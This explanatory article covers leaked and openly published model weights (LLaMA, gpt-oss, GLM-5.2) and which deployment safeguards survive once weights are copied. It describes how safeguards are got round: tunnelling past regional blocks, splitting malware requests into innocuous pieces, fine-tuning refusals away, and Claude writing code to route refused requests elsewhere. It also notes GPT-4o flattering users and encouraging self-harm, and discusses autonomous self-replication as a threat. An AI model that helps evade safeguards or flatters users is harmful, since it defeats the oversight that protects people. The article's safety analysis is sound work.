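# Leaked and openly released model weights, and what they mean for autonomous replication as a safety threshold

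## Which safeguards need the developer to hold the weights?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds to an input. A large model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Most well-known chatbots run only on servers their developers control, but some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023.

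People can copy a model's weights even if the model cannot replicate autonomously, meaning set up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. Deployment safeguards, which are all the measures meant to prevent harm from a model in use, may therefore stop applying before a model gains that ability. This complicates a common claim in AI safety that the safeguards stop applying at the point of autonomous replication, which is a large part of why the ability often counts as a danger threshold. How much this matters depends on which safeguards work only while the developer holds the weights and which ones still work in a copy.

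### Running a model, and who gets to

To run a language model, a computer loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers, and combines the two arithmetically to calculate a likely next fragment of text. It adds that fragment to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The software is free and generic, so the main constraint is hardware. A model with 120 billion weights takes up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and rounding each weight to half a byte reduces that to 60 gigabytes. The smaller version fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which anyone with a credit card can rent by the hour. Much smaller models run on a laptop, while the largest need many processors.

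Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts. Someone who obtains a model's weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model.

A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users only send requests to it. Some hosted models take requests through a chat application, and some through an API, which connects them to other software. A few developers also let customers fine-tune a model, adjusting its behaviour with further training, without giving them the weights. An open-weight model has weights that the developer has published for download. "Open source" is a stricter label, since most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and code, and some attach restrictive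 licences.

Deployment safeguards are either hosted or built in. Hosted safeguards run around the model on the developer's servers, and include access checks, filters, monitoring, bans and withdrawal of the model. Built-in safeguards are part of the weights as a result of training, and include a tendency to refuse harmful requests and a lack of dangerous knowledge.

### A request to a hosted model

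In May 2026 someone asked Claude, the hosted model of the US company Anthropic, for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever and has no licensed treatment, in ways relevant to how well it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic described the case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and did not allege that the researchers intended harm. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous, and according to the application it would be done at a military research institute.

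The developer of a hosted model can check who is sending a request before the model receives it. Anthropic does not offer its service in the countries concerned, but the check failed in this case. The company connected the request to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers, which tunnelled its traffic through US infrastructure to get round the regional block. The platform also used a service that does not keep the content of requests.

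The next safeguard is an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a smaller automated system that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds. Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked every exchange associated with the application.

If the classifier had missed the request, the model itself might still have refused it. Developers use human demonstrations and ratings to train models to decline certain requests, with real but uneven results. In an unrelated case, an Iranian operator was using Claude to build surveillance malware, and Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards held up less consistently once the operator broke the work into innocuous-looking pieces. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues describe how developers train models against known tricks and attackers then find new ones; one crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000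 successful attacks on leading models.

An output filter can screen the model's answer before the user sees it. The developer can also inspect the intermediate text that some models write while working through a problem. If something looks wrong at any of these points, the developer can withhold the answer, log the exchange for a person to examine, or shut the system down.

In the chikungunya case, hosting made the largest difference to monitoring. The classifier had already blocked the request, but the combination of subject and institution led Anthropic to investigate further. It learned that the platform's developers had built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic seems to have learned much of this because the developers also used Claude through other accounts whose content it could read. Monitoring therefore depends on keeping records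 as well as the weights.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and passed its findings to government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed it to send biology requests to more permissive models. The service included a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude had written much of the code for this rerouting, which the operator presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

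So the ban interrupted the activity, and Anthropic was still banning accounts in the cluster when it published. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could notice when the users returned and act again. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigators, then used what it learned to update its classifiers.

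A developer that hosts its model can intervene, but it still has to decide what to block. Anthropic described four other biological cases, in which its safeguards had mixed results. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers on the stronger models restricted the work to two weak ones, and Anthropic judged the help limited. Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unblocked by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons and these researchers were designing new compounds. This is all Anthropic's own account, and it withholds the institutions and countries,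 so outsiders can check little of it.

Finally, a developer that holds the weights can change the model or withdraw it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and thought it overblown because the demonstration had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic complied, but it disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 then returned with a new classifier. Financial Express reported in *Fable 5 is back* that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases by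 Anthropic's count, but also flags more legitimate programming work. Every customer got the repaired version because no other version was available.

### The same request on a private copy

The platform's operator could have downloaded an open-weight model and given it the chikungunya application instead. Some people Anthropic has banned already work partly this way. A China-based user who used Claude to build software for targeting air defences also connected that software to a model they ran on an internal network. Anthropic could cut off the Claude accounts but had no comparable control over the other model.

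A person running a private copy of the model has no account for the developer to check. A licence may forbid the use, but nobody checks the user's identity or location when the program starts. Filters are separate programs, so the user can also leave them off. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, which is useful for businesses that want a well-behaved product, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

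Refusals differ from hosted safeguards because they are in the weights, so an unaltered copy will decline whatever the original declined. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News for *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone". That is true of hosted safeguards, but refusals remain until the copy's owner edits the weights to remove them. The owner can also keep rewording a request to an unedited copy without anyone noticing the attempts.

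Adding knowledge that a model lacks is harder than removing its refusals. If a developer left the relevant virology out of the training data, the model has no hidden answer to uncover, so a user must supply the knowledge through further training. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. Filtering makes misuse harder but does not rule it out. Casper and colleagues argue that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data.

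A developer can't monitor or ban people who run a model on their own machines. The requests and answers stay on those machines, so the developer can't search logs, spot patterns across accounts or report misuse to the authorities. CBS News likewise attributed Anthropic's biological findings partly to the fact that Claude runs on a closed system.

The developer also can't patch or recall a copy of the weights. Deleting the original files leaves every downloaded copy unchanged. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can take a model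 down, which deters casual users, but a determined user can find another site or use a saved copy. The developer can also publish a corrected model, but it can't make people switch, and anyone who wants the faulty behavior has a reason to keep the old version.

| Step | What happens on a hosted model | On a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | The developer can refuse service by identity or region | Gone |
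| Input filter | A classifier can block the request before the model answers | Gone, unless the user chooses to run one |
| Model's own refusal | The model declines, though some rewordings get through | Editable |
| Absence of dangerous knowledge | The model has little to offer even if it complies | Intact at first; further training can reverse it |
| Output filter | A classifier can withhold the answer | Gone, unless the user chooses to run one |
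| Monitoring | The developer can search records and investigate | Gone |
| Ban | The developer closes the account; the user may return | Gone |
| Patch or withdrawal | The developer changes or removes the model for everyone | Gone for copies already made |

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs the model for them, which falls between these columns. That company can check accounts, filter content and ban users much as the original developer would. But the company decides whether to do so, and a customer who dislikes its rules can switch to another company or run the model on a private machine.

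Even when a developer keeps control of its weights, others can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba covertly collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose between May and July 2026, without obtaining Claude's weights. A model trained this way gains some of Claude's skills but, Anthropic warns, lacks its safeguards.

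The table's right-hand column applies whether a model copies its own weights to an outside server, a thief steals them, or the developer publishes them. The same safeguards are lost in each case. Theft may be the most worrying of the human routes, because hosted models are on average more capable than open-weight ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but protection against it is not strong. The Greek outlet Newsit, in *OpenAI και Anthropic*, relayed a Financial Times report in which two unnamed sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels devised by RAND, a US research organisation. At that level, a company can repel ordinary attacks but remains exposed to espionage by the most capable states.

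## What happened when LLaMA leaked in March 2023?

Meta had sent LLaMA's weights to researchers it approved, and one of them appears to have passed them on. Within days anyone could download the weights, though no one had broken into the company. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

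### Access by application

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running the model but required people to apply for the weights. Meta said it would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. Successful applicants received the weights under a non-commercial research licence, which Meta said would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

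Accounts differ on how strictly Meta screened applicants. The Decoder cited numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access without much questioning, while 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* relayed complaints from industry researchers and well-known enthusiasts whom Meta had turned down for no obvious reason. Both could be true if Meta reviewed applications inconsistently.

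Stricter review of applicants could not have ruled out a leak, because each approved applicant downloaded the files and could copy them. OpenAI avoided that problem with GPT-3 by letting people use it only through an API. Meta gave applicants the weights because it thought restricted access was slowing research. Outsiders who can only send requests to a model have trouble finding out why it produces false or biased text, and Meta wanted help with those faults.

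### The torrent

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server for the file's owner to shut down. The Friday date comes from CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* and The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Analytics India Magazine put the post at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time, and attributed it to a user called "llamanon". Time zones don't explain the difference, since it was still Thursday in the United States at that hour.

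Also on 3 March, someone opened a pull request on LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a change that anyone can propose and the project's owners can accept or ignore. This one proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's instructions, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth, and made fun of the application form. Pull requests are public, so visitors to Meta's project could find the link whether or not Meta accepted the change. A second pull request on 4 March linked to copies on Hugging Face.

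The independent AI researcher Shawn Presser, writing as shawwn in *llama-dl*, then found a faster way to download the weights. By his account, the leaker had left a download script in the torrent, along with the personal link that Meta had sent them. The link still worked, and Presser published a script that used it to fetch all the weights in 98 minutes, compared with around six hours by torrent. Meta disabled the link a couple of hours later, and Presser switched his script to a copy on other servers.

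Meta could still disable the link, and did so successfully, but by then this no longer protected the weights. Meta might also have been able to use the link to identify the recipient responsible. The company refused to answer questions from The Verge about the leak's origin or authenticity. Several researchers who had downloaded the files told The Verge that they were genuine, and one of them, Matthew Di Ferrante, had compared them with the official release and found that they matched.

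Meta did not deny the leak in its public statement. A spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

People did all of this without any action by LLaMA itself. They copied the model because they were curious, impatient with the access request form or, in Presser's case, convinced that individual hackers should have the same tools as professional researchers.

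### What the files contained

The leaked download was 235 gigabytes and contained four models of different sizes. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta's researchers introduced the models, gives the number of weights in each and the computing time used for training. At two bytes per weight, the four models add up to almost exactly the size of the download, so the leak seems to have included all of them at full precision.

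| Model | Weights (billions) | Training time (processor-hours) | Size at two bytes per weight | Size at half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 | 82,432 | 13 GB | 3 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 | 135,168 | 26 GB | 7 GB |
| 33B (also called 30B) | 32.5 | 530,432 | 65 GB | 16 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 | 1,022,362 | 130 GB | 33 GB |

Meta had designed the models to be cheap to run. Developers at the time usually tried to get the best performance from a fixed training budget, which favours large models. Touvron and colleagues instead trained smaller models on more text than usual, so that training cost more but each answer cost less. They reported that the 13B model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the weights, and that it ran on a single graphics processor. This made LLaMA more useful both to academics with small budgets and to anyone who picked up a leaked copy.

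In the first days, hardware was an obstacle for most people. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduced a post from a user who had loaded the smallest model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, roughly what a top gaming card has. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint", and that most people did not own hardware that could run the largest model.

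They could rent it, though. Presser quoted a user who said they were running the 65B model on one rented 80-gigabyte processor for $1.50 an hour. The claim is plausible because the user had rounded each weight to one byte, which shrinks the model to about 65 gigabytes. At that price, the computing time Meta used to train the model would have cost about $1.5 million.

Early users also disagreed about how good the models were. Some got poor results, which Presser blamed on bad default settings in Meta's code for choosing each next fragment of text. He was not very impressed either, because the 30B model did not seem able to identify Captain Picard. Touvron and colleagues reported that the 65B model scored 63.4% on a broad set of exam questions, against 77.4% for the best model they knew of. It solved 10.6% of school competition mathematics problems and about a quarter of short programming tasks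 at the first attempt.

### The safeguard that failed

The leaked models had no trained refusals for anyone to remove. They were foundation models, which Meta had trained to continue text but had not yet fine-tuned to behave like an assistant. Touvron and colleagues describe no refusal training, though they did fine-tune one experimental version, LLaMA-I, to make it better at following instructions. They describe filtering the training data to remove duplicates, pages in unwanted languages and low-quality text, but not to remove dangerous knowledge.

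Touvron and colleagues did test the models for bias and toxic language. In one test, they gave the models about 100,000 opening phrases to complete, and an automated service scored each completion from 0 (not toxic) to 1. The 65B model averaged 0.128. When they included an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, the average rose to 0.141. The tests measured bias and toxicity but did not reduce them, and the researchers wrote that the tests were not enough to understand the models' risks fully.

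The safeguard that failed in March 2023 was the application form and licence that restricted access to LLaMA. The model had no other safeguards, so the case shows little about leaks of models with built-in ones.

Chris Meserole, who directed an AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thought the outcome was worse than either full openness or full control. He told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "relatively closed to the public at large, but accessible to every malicious actor". Researchers who respected the licence still had to apply and might be refused, while anyone willing to ignore it could download the model by torrent. Biderman worried that, over time, companies would share less with academics if academics could not keep to the terms for using shared models.

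### The takedown requests

Meta then invoked copyright law, asking Hugging Face on 6 March to take down copies of the weights. Hugging Face complied. One of its employees, osanseviero, posted a notice of one such request in *Legal issue(s)* and invited Meta and the uploader to discuss it in public. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also warned users not to upload the weights.

Two weeks later, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) about Presser's script. In the notice, dated 20 March, the contractor claimed that most or all of the project's forks (other users' copies of it) also infringed. GitHub took down the whole network of 403 repositories the next day.

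Those repositories held a script for downloading the weights, which were stored elsewhere. Removing the script made the weights harder to find, but the torrent kept working. Presser had predicted this in early March, writing that "determined hackers can get it themselves anyway".

Even the GitHub takedown didn't last. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. Under US law, a site that receives a counter-notice can restore the material unless the claimant goes to court. GitHub restored it, and Meta does not appear to have taken the matter further. The dispute therefore left open whether copyright covers model weights at all, which is a weakness in the main legal tool Meta had used. Plagiarism Today also noted a common complaint at the time, that Meta had trained LLaMA on other people's copyrighted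 work without permission and was now claiming copyright in the result.

### What people built

The hardware obstacle shrank quickly. On 10 March, two days after The Verge published Biderman's warning, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that runs LLaMA without a powerful graphics processor. It rounds the weights to save memory, so the smallest model fits on an ordinary laptop. Llama.cpp has since become a standard component of software for running models at home.

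Other people turned the raw models into chatbots. Researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the 7B model on example instructions and answers they had generated with one of OpenAI's models. They called the result Alpaca, said it behaved much like the OpenAI model, and put the cost at under $600. They took down their public demonstration on 21 March because of hosting costs and safety concerns, but left the code and training recipe online. At the end of the month, a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, announced Vicuna, a version of the 13B model fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations users had shared from ChatGPT.

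Only some of this was due to the leak. Meta's form was meant to admit researchers like those at Stanford and Berkeley, and Meta would probably have approved them. The Vicuna group published its model as a set of differences from LLaMA's weights, so users had to get the original from somewhere else. The leak increased the number of people who could use these projects. A hobbyist with a laptop, a torrent and Gerganov's program could now run a Stanford recipe without asking anyone for permission.

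These projects also showed that most of a chatbot's cost lies in the original training. Meta had used 2,048 processors for about three weeks to train the 65B model, while a university group spent a few hundred dollars turning one of the smaller models into a passable assistant.

### Predictions of spam and phishing

When the news broke, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop similarly judged that people could readily use LLaMA to produce spam or disinformation, but that fine-tuning it for more harmful work would take a fair amount of skill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote more generally that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability after it was too late to withdraw the model.

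The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were sceptical. They wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time, but that there did not seem to be any documented cases. They did not count students who cheated with ChatGPT or websites full of AI-written filler, because the people responsible did not mean to cause harm. Presser agreed with them about LLaMA. He recalled similar alarm in 2019 over OpenAI's GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that hardly anyone cared about four years later. But he allowed that releases like LLaMA's might become dangerous within the following ten years.

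On 6 June, three months after the leak, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They were the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. They wrote that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely, and accused the company of failing to carry out any meaningful risk assessment. They also reported that ChatGPT refused to write a message from someone posing as a person's son who needs money, a common type of fraud, while LLaMA wrote it.

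That comparison showed that LLaMA could help a fraudster, as expected of a model with no refusal training, but it did not show that any fraudster had used it. The senators' examples of actual use were much milder. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" criminals adopting the model for spam and cybercrime. Their clearest evidence of harm involved other AI systems. They cited pornographic deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, and malware, phishing and fraud in which people had used ChatGPT, a hosted model.

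By June 2023, the predicted wave of misuse had not shown up in the evidence LLaMA's critics used. This is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote within days of the leak, too early to see its effects. More importantly, nobody has records of what people typed into LLaMA at home, and a phishing email carries no reliable sign of which model wrote it.

Meta was better placed than most to look for signs of misuse, since spammers work on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The senators asked whether it had tracked LLaMA's use in fraud and spam campaigns against its own users, and requested any findings. Even a good count of such campaigns would not have shown the marginal risk, which is harder to measure. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If a spammer could get the same email out of ChatGPT by slightly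 rewording the request, the spammer might have switched to LLaMA without sending any more spam.

The senators accepted that open access helps outsiders find and fix faults and that closed models could concentrate power in a few companies, and they did not argue that models should stay closed. But they asked whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API or letting researchers run it in an environment Meta controlled. Either arrangement would have preserved Meta's hosted safeguards but limited researchers' freedom to examine and alter the model, which was the reason Meta gave for sharing it.

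### NovelAI, Miqu and the record of thefts

Other models leaked before and after LLaMA. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image model soon circulated by torrent. NovelAI announced the breach and kept selling its service, while hobbyists ran the leaked model and blended its weights into new models.

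In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He did not demand its removal but suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral.

Mistral could be relaxed about Miqu because it was an old model, while Meta was trying to defend a new one, LLaMA. Neither company could retrieve the copies that other people had saved, and nor could NovelAI. Outsiders broke into NovelAI, but LLaMA and Miqu seem to have leaked through people who had legitimate access, so better defences against hackers would not have stopped those leaks.

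As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights, but some weights had still spread without their developers' permission. LLaMA and Miqu are consistent with the absence of confirmed thefts because they spread through recipients. NovelAI is harder to reconcile with it, because the company confirmed that it had lost proprietary software and source code, and working models were among the files that circulated.

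### From the leak to Llama 2

Meta kept sharing models after the leak. Guzman (2023) reported in March, in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, that the company would continue its open research practices. On 18 July, Meta announced Llama 2 in partnership with Microsoft, this time offering the weights to the general public. The licence allowed many commercial uses, subject to a policy that prohibited some harmful ones.

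Meta was already moving toward open releases before the leak, and there is little evidence that the leak forced it to continue. Touvron and colleagues had said in February that they planned to release larger models, and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist regarded open models as key to the company's commercial success. The leak may have made the decision easier, since it had shown how little an application form could do to limit access once the files were out.

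The larger change was that Meta released versions of Llama 2 it had fine-tuned for conversation, alongside the raw versions. Human reviewers had compared pairs of the model's answers and labelled them for safety and helpfulness, and Meta used those judgements to train the model further. The chat versions therefore refused some requests that LLaMA would have answered. Meta had given up most of its control over who could have the weights and now relied on training that anyone with a copy could try to undo.

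## What changes when a developer publishes the weights on purpose?

A developer that publishes its weights loses the same hosted safeguards as one whose weights leak, and just as permanently. But because it decides whether and when to publish, it can first test the model, retrain it and choose a licence.

The licence gives the least protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly prohibited. Some developers set almost no conditions. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

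Delaying publication gives the developer and its partners time to look for problems. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. A developer can keep requiring registration for as long as it hosts a model, but Z.ai's restrictions ended when it published the weights.

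A developer can also choose not to publish its weights, but that only controls its own model. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when to release weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Why OpenAI trained gpt-oss to do harm

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. Developers had usually estimated the risks of such a release by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argued that this tests the wrong version of the model, because a determined attacker would alter the weights first. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, therefore trained dangerous versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and tested those. They called the method malicious fine-tuning and did not release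 the resulting models.

They considered an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could afford a lot of extra training.

The researchers removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for the desired kind. Here they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The model stopped refusing almost entirely and kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

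OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a capability threshold called High. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had judged that its hosted model o3 was below High, so the researchers used o3 as a reference point. They did not test self-improvement, the framework's third category, because gpt-oss was far from High there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

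### The biology and cybersecurity tests

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while answering questions. The training material included published biology datasets, questions developed with specialists, and laboratory protocols with errors that o3 had inserted for the model to find. They then tested whether the model could plan, spot errors and supply the practical know-how that written instructions often leave out. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests.

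For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. They held back a professional-level set of puzzles for testing. They also built five simulated networks where an attacker must complete a series of steps.

The table compares the fine-tuned versions with o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

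| Test | What the model has to do | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions on practical know-how about biological threats | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
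| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose failed experiments | Lower | Clearly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Answer questions on pathogens, virology and molecular biology | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek |
| Professional puzzles | Break into flawed programs | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Carry out an attack in several steps | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

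Fine-tuning improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On the Gryphon test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the estimate for human experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tests, and web searches rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone privately searching published code for flaws might manage that many, but an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

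OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's dangerous knowledge by filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving several biology datasets. The halving had no clear effect, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. More thorough filtering might still work, because half a dataset can contain most of what a model needs to learn.

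OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small.

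### Was the added harm really small?

The evidence that gpt-oss was below High is fairly good for August 2025. OpenAI's researchers had better training methods than most attackers would, yet they couldn't get the model past o3 overall. But they acknowledged that their training datasets were small, their tools were basic and they had not tried restoring the material OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also can't recall the weights, so people can apply later methods to them.

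More testing would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who warned Canadian legislators that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". After extensive tests of its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

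The finding that gpt-oss added little harm also depends on the comparison with other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models for harm, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes their conclusion more believable, because gpt-oss would add less harm compared with more dangerous existing models. TroubleshootingBench is the main evidence against the conclusion. Its questions use protocols that scientists had followed themselves and that were not available online, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. Both the original and fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models on that test.

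A bigger problem is that the marginal risk of a release depends on what others have already published. If the Chinese companies had kept their weights private, gpt-oss would have been a much larger advance for open-weight models, even with the same abilities. Once OpenAI published gpt-oss, it became part of the baseline for the next developer. Suppose ten developers each release a model that scores three points higher than the last. Together they raise the score of open-weight models by thirty points, but each can truthfully say that it added only three. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning and recommended that developers also consider a model's absolute risk.

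In comparing an open-weight model with o3, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model. But OpenAI can ban that attacker or withdraw o3, so an open-weight model that gives the same help today can still carry more risk.

The result also depends on who the attacker is. A government laboratory may learn nothing from a model that would greatly help a novice, and Zhang criticises developers for often leaving their assumptions about the attacker unstated. OpenAI was more explicit than most, but it tested with a skilled attacker's resources and used a threshold based on helping novices. This combination seems reasonable even though a novice probably couldn't assemble the necessary training data, because a skilled person could do the fine-tuning once and share the result with any number of novices.

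Despite these problems, a developer needs to consider marginal risk. Withholding a model that is no more dangerous than those already available prevents little harm and gives up the benefits of publishing. But a series of releases may be unsafe even if each one adds little risk, and no single developer controls the series.

### GLM-5.2 and the tasks it did not refuse

Ten months after gpt-oss, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes. That is about six times the size of the entire LLaMA leak, so running it takes several data-centre processors. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability on par with that of a leading US model from December 2025.

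SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive cyber or dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relayed these findings from TechCrunch and added that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

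GLM-5.2 still refuses some requests, despite SaferAI's finding. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, such as requests for help with sabotage, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks to get around the refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). CAISI had not presented those tasks as malicious. In biology, the model answered sensitive questions more often than US models did, but less often than other Chinese models. It seems to have refused mainly when the user made the harmful purpose obvious.

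Some of the difference in refusals between GLM-5.2 and the US models may also come from filters rather than training. CAISI tested the US models with their developers' filters on, as an ordinary customer would encounter them. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might use in its hosted service. Anyone else who downloads the model can also run it without those filters.

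More refusals would not necessarily have been better, since security professionals build exploits to find out which flaws need fixing. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its servers, hosted models blocked some of that work, so the company used GLM-5.2.

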